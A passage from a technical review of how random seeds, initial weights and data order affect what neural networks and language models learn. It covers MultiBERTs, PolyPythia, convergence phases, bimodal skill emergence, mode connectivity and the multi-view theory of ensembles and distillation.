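Each MultiBERT took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. On most standard tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new runs. It beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. These exceptions could be due to chance or to small differences in the training setup.

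Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, using template sentences about 60 occupations. They defined bias as the correlation between a model's tendency to link each occupation with male or female pronouns and the share of men and women in that job in the United States. Accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining seed, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range came from the seeds used to train the coreference classifier, but the pretraining seed contributed a lot.

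This variation can mislead researchers who are testing a remedy. Sellam and colleagues trained each model for 50,000 more steps on text in which they had randomly swapped the gender of pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but the correlations for individual treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher who compared one treated model with an unrelated untreated one could therefore have concluded that the treatment increased bias. Sellam and colleagues avoided this error by comparing each model with its own treated version.

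They also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty. It repeatedly draws random samples of both seeds and test examples, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on which seeds and examples were used. For instance, pretraining entirely on the swapped text seemed to reduce bias further, from 0.26 to 0.19. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks convincing, but resampling the occupations too raised it to 0.132.

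The range from 0.1 to 0.7 may therefore exaggerate how much the models differ. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on bias tests, which they suspect come mostly from unreliable tests.

### Fifty Pythia runs and two failures

Each PolyPythia run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. The training program shuffles whole documents, then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes both the order of the sequences and where each one begins and ends.

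Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds of the same size. The individual answers agreed less. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the original one using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a test has four options and both runs choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that the early peak is an artefact of every model starting with the same wrong default answers.

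They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the models' activations, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The probes' accuracy followed similar curves across seeds, with most of the improvement between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the information becomes available at about the same time in every run. These results don't establish whether the runs store it in the same way, because the researchers trained new probes for each model and measured changes in representation only between successive versions of the same run.

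Two of the 50 runs went wrong, both of them training the model with 410 million weights (seeds 3 and 4). Their training loss jumped suddenly, and their final accuracy on at least one test was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. To investigate, van der Wal and colleagues described the weights of each saved version with 14 statistics and used a hidden Markov model to sort the versions into five states. The stable runs went through the states in order. The two outliers reached the third state early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier state.

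The outliers began to deviate long before their test scores dropped. But reliably predicting a run's final accuracy from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so the method can't yet save much computing by stopping bad runs early. The failures also complicate comparisons of features, because a feature may be missing from one of these two runs due to a training failure rather than the ordinary variation between healthy runs.

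### Comparing whole predictions

Kappa uses only a model's chosen answers, but a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these full sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For models A and B in a given context, it is

KL(A‖B) = Σₛ p_A(s) log [ p_A(s) / p_B(s) ]

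where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the expected KL divergence between two runs with randomly chosen seeds. Its highest possible value is therefore 0, and a more negative value means less agreement.

Suppose a language has only two words, "tea" and "coffee". In some context, run A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while run B gives 0.5 to each. With natural logarithms,

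KL(A‖B) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37
KL(B‖A) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

The two directions give different values. Either run could be drawn first, so the expected divergence is their average, 0.44, and convergence is −0.44.

Some earlier studies correlated the models' predictions instead, which can be misleading. Two untrained models give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so their predictions are almost the same, but the tiny differences between token probabilities are random, so the correlation is close to zero. Two models' predictions can also correlate almost perfectly when the models rank tokens the same way but one is much more confident.

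### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer and colleagues measured convergence throughout training for five PolyPythia seeds at each of the five sizes, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Common tokens more likely, whatever the context |
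| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Increasingly based on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Better use of context, including long contexts |

The first two phases have simple explanations. Every model begins with nearly uniform predictions because its random starting weights are small. The easiest way to improve on these predictions is to learn how often each token occurs, and all the runs learn nearly the same frequencies because they train on the same text.

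The third phase is more surprising, because the runs become less alike while every model's predictions keep improving. This can happen if the models learn the same things in different orders. Suppose the two-word language has two contexts, and the next word is always "tea" after the first and always "coffee" after the second. The table shows the probability each run gives to the correct word in each context, and the average over the two contexts of the loss, which is −ln of that probability.

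| Stage | Run A | Run B | Average loss of each run | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know only word frequencies | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each has learned one context | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| Both have learned both contexts | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

At the second stage, both runs have improved, but they have learned to use different contexts, so they agree less than when neither used context. They agree again once each has learned to use the contexts the other learned first. Real runs may also diverge because they learn different, only partly correct rules for using the same context, in which case more training may not make them agree again.

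The fourth phase begins at about the time when models start to benefit from longer contexts, which researchers associate with the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated phrases. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help to stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the timing coincides. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, also peaks at about this time. Pythia's training program raises it gradually until around step 2,000 and then lowers it, and the smaller weight changes could also help the runs to settle. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule may have affected the early phases.

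Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged at all and ended training about as far apart as they began. The learning rate can't fully explain this, because the three smallest sizes used the same learning rates but still converged differently. The outlier runs can't easily explain it either. The five seeds include seed 3, one of the two that failed at 410 million weights, and a failed run would probably make the largest models look less alike.

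Convergence followed a broadly similar pattern, including the later phases, when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. The MultiBERTs also went through the later phases, diverging and then slowly reconverging. They have no saved versions between the start of training and step 20,000, so nobody can check them for the first two phases.

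### Which predictions agree

The average hides large differences between tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped text positions by the token that actually came next. Agreement levelled off at a fairly high value during the third phase when that token was common, but collapsed when it was rare, leaving the finished models with less agreement than before training.

Runs also agreed more when the next word was a function word, such as "the", "she", "of" or "must", than when it was a noun, verb or adjective. For nouns, agreement ended at or below its initial level. Among verbs, runs agreed more on base and simple past forms than on forms ending in "-ing". Function words are mostly common, so this pattern overlaps with the effect of word frequency, but frequency still had an effect of its own in a regression that included both.

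In a list of example tokens, the models agreed most closely before endings such as "ptions" and "ied", where the preceding letters leave few possibilities. The expected divergence was 0.01 to 0.04 before these endings and 2.87 before "LEY", a fragment in capital letters that probably belongs to a name. Agreement was also strong wherever the finished model could predict the next token very easily. Among less predictable tokens, agreement depended little on how hard the token was to predict.

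One would expect these patterns if runs agree most where the training data gives them the most evidence. The data contains "the" in many contexts but may contain a rare name only a few times, so a model's predictions about the name depend more on what it happened to learn from similar words. The study doesn't test this explanation directly.

### Skills that only some runs learn

Averages can also mislead if some runs learn a skill and others don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small language models on addition. To make the task easier, the models wrote the digits of each answer in reverse order and received hints about each digit's position. They trained on sums of length up to 35 and were tested on sums of length 40. The researchers trained 200 seeds for every model size, varying the size by changing either the number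 of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

At many sizes, the scores had two peaks. Some runs solved most of the longer sums and others solved hardly any, with few in between. This can make a skill seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose successful runs always score 90% and unsuccessful ones always score 0%:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
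|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Medium | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the medium and large models. Nearly half of the medium models had learned the skill, but a researcher who trained one model per size would most likely see the jump and might conclude that only the large model is big enough to learn it.

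In the real results, too, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly changed gradually. The first appearance of very successful runs was truly abrupt. It came when models reached three layers or two heads per layer, and the two peaks appeared almost at once. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum size needed to learn the skill. Success became the usual outcome only in larger models.

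A sudden jump can also be an artefact of scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a small improvement per digit can produce a large rise in the score. To check for this, the researchers replaced the score with the highest loss on any single digit of the answer, which changes smoothly as predictions improve. The results still had two peaks.

On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, average accuracy fell over a range of widths as the models grew wider, then rose again. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving as width increased. A skill can therefore seem to get worse with size even though the models that learn it get better.

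Zhao and colleagues also looked for two peaks in language tasks. They trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences, including statements turned into questions. These examples fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main auxiliary verb to the front". The rules give different results for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With a training mixture that favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models applied it every time, but some never did. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. The six-layer models were thus more systematic, but chance still affected which rule they adopted.

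The experiment with a large pretrained model is weaker evidence. The researchers took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further with 80 different random seeds. A tenth of the training text came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options. One group of runs scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the main difference was whether a run had learned to answer in the right format. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment did not repeat pretraining. A version with 1.5 billion weights reliably learned the format from the same mix of text.

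Even in the Qwen experiment, the distribution of ordinary training loss across runs had a single smooth peak, so these results don't imply that every skill divides runs into two groups.

### Evidence from larger models

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models, each with 7 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens in the same order. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has just 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

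These small spreads don't rule out skills on which scores cluster around two separate values across seeds. The models scored close to chance on standard MMLU, so that test can't show whether some seeds would have learned it sooner. One 13-billion-parameter model improved suddenly on MMLU after about 800 billion tokens, but we would need more seeds to know whether that timing varies by seed.

In other large experiments, how much results varied between seeds depended on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-weight models from eight seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag was fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores from three seeds were within half a point of each other, but the averages hid a variation of 1.6 points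 on a grammar test. The method under study changed the grammar score by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed.

Training failures also occur above the PolyPythia sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its pretraining comparisons, with models of up to 3.1 billion weights. One run at 1.3 billion weights failed to converge. The paper describes independent repetition as uncommon at this scale. There is even less public evidence about frontier models, whose developers rarely publish results from repeated pretraining.

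### Similar outputs and different insides

Almost all of these results concern outputs, which can agree even when the models' features differ. De Varda and colleagues tracked how units matched between Pythia seeds during training. These matches followed a similar course to the predictions but were still weak at the end of training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found another sign of internal differences. They fine-tuned a 160-million-weight Pythia model to favour a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. When both models came from the same pretraining run, the second model became more likely to name the animal than any of the control models in 97% of cases, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from runs with different starting weights and data order,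 this happened in only 19% of cases, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The numbers evidently affect a model much more strongly if it shares the first model's weights, although some of the effect carries over between seeds.

Traces of the starting weights can also survive training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) showed that a trained model's starting seed could be identified, even when models were trained on identical data in the same order. Such a trace may have little to do with the features a model uses, so it doesn't show that the features differ.

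*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, based on a two-layer model and Pythia-70M, that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features in rotated directions. That would explain how the networks can make similar predictions even though their individual units match poorly. But when Nelson and colleagues compared two Pythia-160M seeds, most of the mismatch remained even under the best linear map.

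## Initial weights, data order and the point at which runs separate

Most experiments so far changed several random choices at once. The 100 fine-tuned BERT models, for example, differed in both the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so comparing them can't show which difference led some models to a different rule. To find out, researchers have to control each source separately. They can also copy a partly trained network and continue training the copies with different random choices to see when in training the outcome settles.

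### Varying one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of variation, changing only that source and fixing the rest. Any difference between those 100 networks therefore comes from that source.

The weakness of this design is that the answer may depend on the values at which the other seeds are fixed. Suppose two sets of starting weights and two data orders give these scores:

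| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Weights 2 | 50% | 90% |

Both sets of weights average 70%, and so do both data orders, so the differences between runs come only from how weights and order are combined. A crossed design reveals this by training a network for every combination. Using only order 1 would lead someone to conclude that weights 1 are better, and using only order 2 would reverse that conclusion.

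*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) used a crossed design to separate the two sources of variation that changed together in the 100 BERT models. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied only the data order. The table compares their designs with those of earlier studies. A dash means the researchers did not add a new classifier to a pretrained model.

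| Study | What they trained | Initial weights | New classifier | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yosinski and colleagues | Image classifiers | Varied | – | Not stated |
| Mehrer and colleagues | Image classifiers | Varied | – | Fixed |
| Li and colleagues | Networks that judge brackets | Crossed with order | – | Crossed with weights |
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT, pretraining | Varied | – | Varied |
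| van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia, pretraining | Varied | – | Varied |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7-billion-weight models, pretraining | Varied | – | Fixed |
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuning | Fixed | Varied | Varied |
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuning | Fixed | Crossed with order | Crossed with classifier |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Image models, fine-tuning | Fixed | Fixed, by their account | Varied |

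### Crossing classifier weights with data orders

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on four tasks: recognising paraphrases (MRPC), entailment (RTE), grammatical sentences (CoLA) and positive film reviews (SST). They combined 25 sets of initial classifier weights with 25 data orders on each of the first three tasks, for 625 runs per task, and 15 with 15 on SST, for 225 runs. The total was 2,100 runs. The classifier has 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the model.

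They measured the standard deviation of the scores over all runs, over runs that shared a classifier seed, and over runs that shared a data order. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | All runs | Same classifier weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Fixing either the initial classifier weights or the data order hardly reduces the spread between runs. Squaring the standard deviations gives rough shares of the variance. On CoLA, runs with the same classifier weights keep 79% of the variance (0.090² ÷ 0.101²), so the weights by themselves account for about 21%. The data order by itself accounts for about 12%. On MRPC and RTE, neither accounts for more than about 10%. On SST, the order accounts for about a quarter and the classifier weights for almost nothing,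 although rounding makes those two figures unreliable.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initial weights and data order contribute comparably. Most of the variance, though, can't be attributed to either one alone. It depends on the particular combination of the two or on something else that varied, and one run per combination isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

They also report that the best and worst seeds of each kind differ significantly on every task. This test is too lenient, because they picked the best and worst after looking at the scores. With 25 equally good seeds, chance alone would typically produce a p-value of about 0.008, and several of their p-values are close to that. The clearest exceptions are the classifier weights on MRPC (0.000002) and the data order on SST (0.000013). One set of classifier weights also ranked first on two tasks, second on another and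 third on the last, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Much of this variation has little to do with which features a model learned. On the three smaller datasets, some runs did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, excluding test-set noise. The standard deviation was 2.08 percentage points for the larger BERT and 0.21 for the smaller one, the size that McCoy and colleagues used. So the spread that Dodge and colleagues found may reflect the instability of the larger model more than a general property of fine-tuning.

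### Cases where the order decided the rule

Tartaglini and colleagues started with image models pretrained with CLIP, a method that trains models to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned the models to classify two objects in a picture as the same or different, using one kind of object, and then tested them on three unfamiliar kinds.

Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on random squiggles with five seeds. With four, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographed objects, but with the fifth it did substantially worse on all three. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters generalised well with three seeds and much less well with the other two. The researchers attribute these differences to how the program grouped the training images into batches, since every run began with the same pretrained weights. But each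 model also received a new linear classifier, and such layers normally start from random weights, so the conclusion holds only if those weights were the same in every run.

The evidence from the bracket-judging networks is less open to that doubt, because Li and colleagues controlled both seeds. They used more seeds for the initial weights than for the data order, and more seeds tend to produce a wider range of accuracy. They therefore compared the range over three randomly chosen weight seeds with the range over the three data orders. Initial weights and data order had similar effects on accuracy on the unfamiliar strings.

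Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a result similar to the two-by-two example above. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about distances, angles and other relations among 5,175 cities, each identified only by a code number. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two regions.

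The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten of the runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights would do with other orders, or its order with other weights. A good run's success therefore depended on the pairing, and its initial weights could not be relied on to produce another good run with a different order.

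They also tested whether the difference lay in the models' internal representations. They trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's activations in the fifth of six layers, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor models to reproduce the good model's next-token probabilities, accuracy stayed at about 7%. This is unusually direct evidence that two runs with nearly the same outputs can differ internally in a way that affects later performance, though it comes from a small artificial world. A similar transfer between two seeds of Pythia-160M gave 40% accuracy on two-step questions, compared with 26% for a control that preserved the model's own activations.

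### Does one source matter more?

Tang and colleagues offer another comparison in their experiments on number sequences that pass on a preference for an animal. The table shows the share of second models that named the animal more readily than every control did, and the median increase among those models.

| What the two Pythia-160M models shared | Share | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
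| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The initial weights matter more here. In a parallel test with OLMo models, sharing the training corpus helped somewhat more than sharing the initial weights, so this ranking doesn't always hold.

By contrast, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that how much each kind of text contributes at different stages of pretraining may depend slightly more on data order than on initial weights. It used Pythia-160M runs released as varying only one of the two. But Tang and colleagues found that the runs released as varying only the initial weights in fact have the same initial weights and data order as the original model, and still ended about as far from it as the reordered runs. The comparison therefore probably doesn't isolate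 the effect of initial weights.

Studies of image classifiers also disagree. Jordan cites one in which fixing the initial weights made predictions more alike but fixing the data order did not, and another in which data order had the larger effect.

In Summers and Dinneen's experiments with a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, 10.5% when only rounding in the cuDNN library varied, and 10.7% when everything varied. The similarity of internal activations, measured by CKA, also depended little on the source. Each source alone produces nearly the whole effect, so the effects aren't additive, and it only partly makes sense to ask what share each contributes. This may explain why nobody has settled that question.

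### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how long the data order can still change where a run ends up. Their branching experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies.
3. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
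4. Measure the error along the straight line between their final weights.

The two copies count as linearly connected, and so as being in the same loss basin, if the highest error on the line between them is less than two percentage points above their average error. The test covered many values of k, with three sets of initial weights and three pairs of copies per set.

| Network | Images | Copies stay connected from | Share of training |
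|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, when two copies separated at step 0, networks with weights between theirs did no better than guessing, so identical starting weights were not enough to bring two runs of these networks to the same basin.

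Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the VGG-16 and ResNet-20 copies for the full length after the split, whatever the value of k. The results did not change, so the pattern depends on the state the network had reached when the copies separated.

The exact times depend on the measure. The table uses error on test images. When measured by error on training images, ResNet-50 reached this point later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any step tested. Connected networks can still differ. Among the fine-tuned BERT models, most of the variation in rule-following was between models in the same basin.

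Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a while, then let one source of randomness vary. Even when they waited for 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when the source varied from the start. This result is compatible with runs settling into one basin early, because most of the spread in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is test-set noise, as Jordan showed, and connected networks can still make different individual mistakes.

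### Changing a single weight

Ordinary training keeps adding randomness, so the branching experiment can't show how small a disturbance is enough to separate two runs. Summers and Dinneen trained a network twice with every source of randomness fixed, changing one first-layer weight in the second run by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both scored about 90%.

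Across 100 runs with this tiny change, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, about as many as with entirely new initial weights. The same happened on ImageNet, but on MNIST the change produced roughly half the usual disagreement. A linear model gave identical predictions every time, but adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the effect. Jordan reproduced the main result and found that it depends on how long training lasts.

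In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 to a chosen step, copied it, disturbed one copy once, and trained both on identical batches. At the start of training, disturbing one weight reliably put the copies in different basins. After only 0.5% of training, the same disturbances left much smaller barriers between the copies. After half of training, a barrier appeared only if the disturbance reached about a tenth the size of the initial weights.

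Frankle and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 becomes stable after 3% of training, but they trained copies of it on different batches, which disturbs the copies at every step. A network can withstand a single small disturbance earlier in training than it can withstand thousands.

The evidence suggests that the copies differ in what they compute, not only in the order of their units. Kwok and colleagues realigned the units, but this did not lower the barriers. The activations in the last block had also moved apart, more so when the disturbance was earlier or larger. Better alignment methods might still find a match.

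A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate both made training steadier, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start. Pretrained networks are generally much steadier than new ones, but longer pretraining does not always help. On two of five language tasks, a MultiBERT fine-tuned after its full 2 million pretraining steps showed larger barriers than the same model fine-tuned from earlier checkpoints.

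### Repeatable but not typical

Fixing the seed and using deterministic software lets someone else reproduce a network and check a result. But that network is only one of many that the training procedure could have produced, and it may not be representative. Three of Yang and Park's 278 models scored 40% or more on the mixed test. A researcher who happened to choose one of those three seeds would get the same high score every time they repeated the pretraining and fine-tuning, although about 99% of seeds would give a lower one.

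A reliable comparison of two training methods needs several seeds for each method, because using the same seed for both doesn't make a single pair of runs a fair comparison. A new method changes the weights by far more than the smallest possible amount, so the two runs separate as if they had different seeds, and the difference between them includes random variation from both.

The number of seeds needed to find a feature depends on how common it is. If half of all runs learn it, five runs will include at least one example 97% of the time. Of Yang and Park's 278 models, 15 (5.4%) scored 30% or more. At that rate, five runs would include no such model about three-quarters of the time.

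## How chance selects among features that would serve equally well

Copies of a network that separate in the first steps of training usually end up in different loss basins, while copies that separate later usually don't. This shows when chance matters, but not how it affects which features a network learns. One possible explanation is that the training data contains several features that would each be enough for the task, and once a network has learned one, learning the others no longer reduces the loss.

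### Wheels or windows

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) developed this explanation for image classifiers in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs of cars show all of these, so a network that has learned only wheels gets most cars right. It fails on the few photographs that don't show the wheels, such as some taken from the front. Allen-Zhu and Li call each sufficient feature a view, and data with several views per class multi-view.

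Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. In the first class, 80% of examples contain both v₁ and v₂, 10% contain only v₁, and 10% contain only v₂. Each example also contains a faint trace of one of the other class's features. For example, a car's headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes. A network that learns only v₁ can classify 90% of the first class correctly.

Once a network has learned v₁, further training does little to teach it v₂. Standard classification training changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An example with p = 0.5 therefore has 50 times as much influence as one with p = 0.99. For this network, p is close to 1 on every example that contains v₁, including the 80% that also contain v₂. The network could have learned v₂ from those examples, but they now hardly affect the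 weights.

Only the 10% of examples with v₂ alone still have much influence. In the theory, these are too few for the network to learn v₂, so it memorises them using their random noise instead. The network finishes with 100% accuracy on the training examples and 90% on new ones.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

The random starting weights give each feature a slightly different strength, w, which measures how well the best-placed unit already responds to it. If a feature grows faster the stronger it is, a small lead can become decisive. A simple version of this is

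dw/dt = w², which has the solution w(t) = 1 / (1/w(0) − t)

Suppose wheels start at 0.11 and windows at 0.10, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Wheels | Windows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

For most of this time the two features look about equally strong, and then the wheel feature outgrows the other. If dw/dt = w, both features would grow exponentially and their ratio would stay at 1.1.

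The equation simplifies the paper's dynamics. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU whose output for a small input z is proportional to z^q, which makes a feature's early growth proportional to w^(q−1). Their main text sets q = 4, so growth is cubic and the gap between the features becomes wider. By the time wheels reach 1, windows have reached 0.52 under the square law but only 0.23 under the cubic law. The simple equation also makes the strength of wheels go to infinity just after time 9, whereas in the network growth slows as 1 − p shrinks.

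Without the smoothing, the lead would stay at 0.01, because an ordinary ReLU has the same slope for every positive input and both features in this two-layer network would grow at the same speed. Depth might have a similar effect to smoothing. If a signal passes through three weights in a row, each equal to w, the effect of changing any one of them is proportional to w², the product of the other two.

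The starting weights don't decide the race alone, because a feature that appears more strongly in the data grows faster. If the two features grow at rates S₁w³ and S₂w³, solving the equations shows that the first one wins when

w₁(0) / w₂(0) > √(S₂/S₁)

This is the condition in the proof, apart from a small safety margin, where S depends on the fourth power of a feature's strength in the training examples. If windows appear 10% more strongly than wheels, wheels need a 21% head start to win, because 1.1² = 1.21. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that random starting weights still give the weaker feature a non-negligible chance of winning.

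### What the theorems establish

The full data model has k classes with two features each, and all 2k features are perpendicular directions. An input consists of k² patches, like the pieces of an image. A few patches contain the features of the correct class, a few contain weaker features of other classes, and the rest contain noise. In most examples, both features of the correct class are strong. In a fraction μ of examples, called single-view examples, one of the two is weak.

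Allen-Zhu and Li train a two-layer convolutional network, using the whole dataset at every step. They prove that the following holds with high probability for its errors on new examples.

| Classifier | Error |
|---|---|
| One network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ |
| Several networks with their outputs averaged (an ensemble) | At most 0.001μ |
| One network trained to match the ensemble | At most 0.001μ |
| One network trained further to match a second network | At most 0.26μ |

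A single network learns just one feature for nearly every class, so it misclassifies about half of the single-view examples. In the two-class illustration, the share of single-view examples, μ, is 20%, which gives the 10% error. An ensemble does better because each network learns its features independently of the others. If a network is equally likely to learn either of a class's two features, the chance that all ten networks in an ensemble fail to learn a particular one is 1 in 1,024.

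Distillation trains a network to match another model's output probabilities. It works here because the probabilities contain more information than the labels. An ensemble gives a car with catlike headlights a small score for "cat", and a network can reproduce all such scores only by learning both cat features. In the last row of the table, the second network has learned about half the features the first one lacks. Distillation adds these to the first network, which then lacks only about a quarter of all features.

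The theorems hold when the number of classes, k, is sufficiently large, but they don't establish that 10 or 100 is enough. In the main text's setting, the weak feature of a single-view example has a strength of around k^−0.01. For 100 classes this is 0.95, which is hardly weak. The appendix covers a wider range of settings, including one where the strength is about 0.4 for 100 classes.

### Evidence from ResNets and ensembles

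Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks of several ResNet designs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. The table shows test accuracy.

| Network | One network | Ensemble of ten | Sum of ten, trained as one network | One network distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 79.2% |

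The ensembles are four to five points more accurate than single networks, whose accuracy has a standard deviation of less than half a point, so the gain doesn't come from outvoting a few failed runs. It doesn't come from size either, because training the ten networks jointly gives worse results than training one. The theory can explain why joint training does worse, since training jointly reduces 1 − p for all ten networks as soon as any of them has learned a sufficient feature.

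Distilled networks also seem to be more alike. Ten ResNet-28-2 networks distilled from the ensemble averaged 78.9%, and combining them raised this by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the original ten. The smaller gain is consistent with each distilled network having already learned most of the available features.

Combining networks trained from different seeds doesn't always improve accuracy. On artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, which has no multi-view structure, ensembles were hardly more accurate than single networks, even though test accuracy varied more between those networks than between the ResNets.

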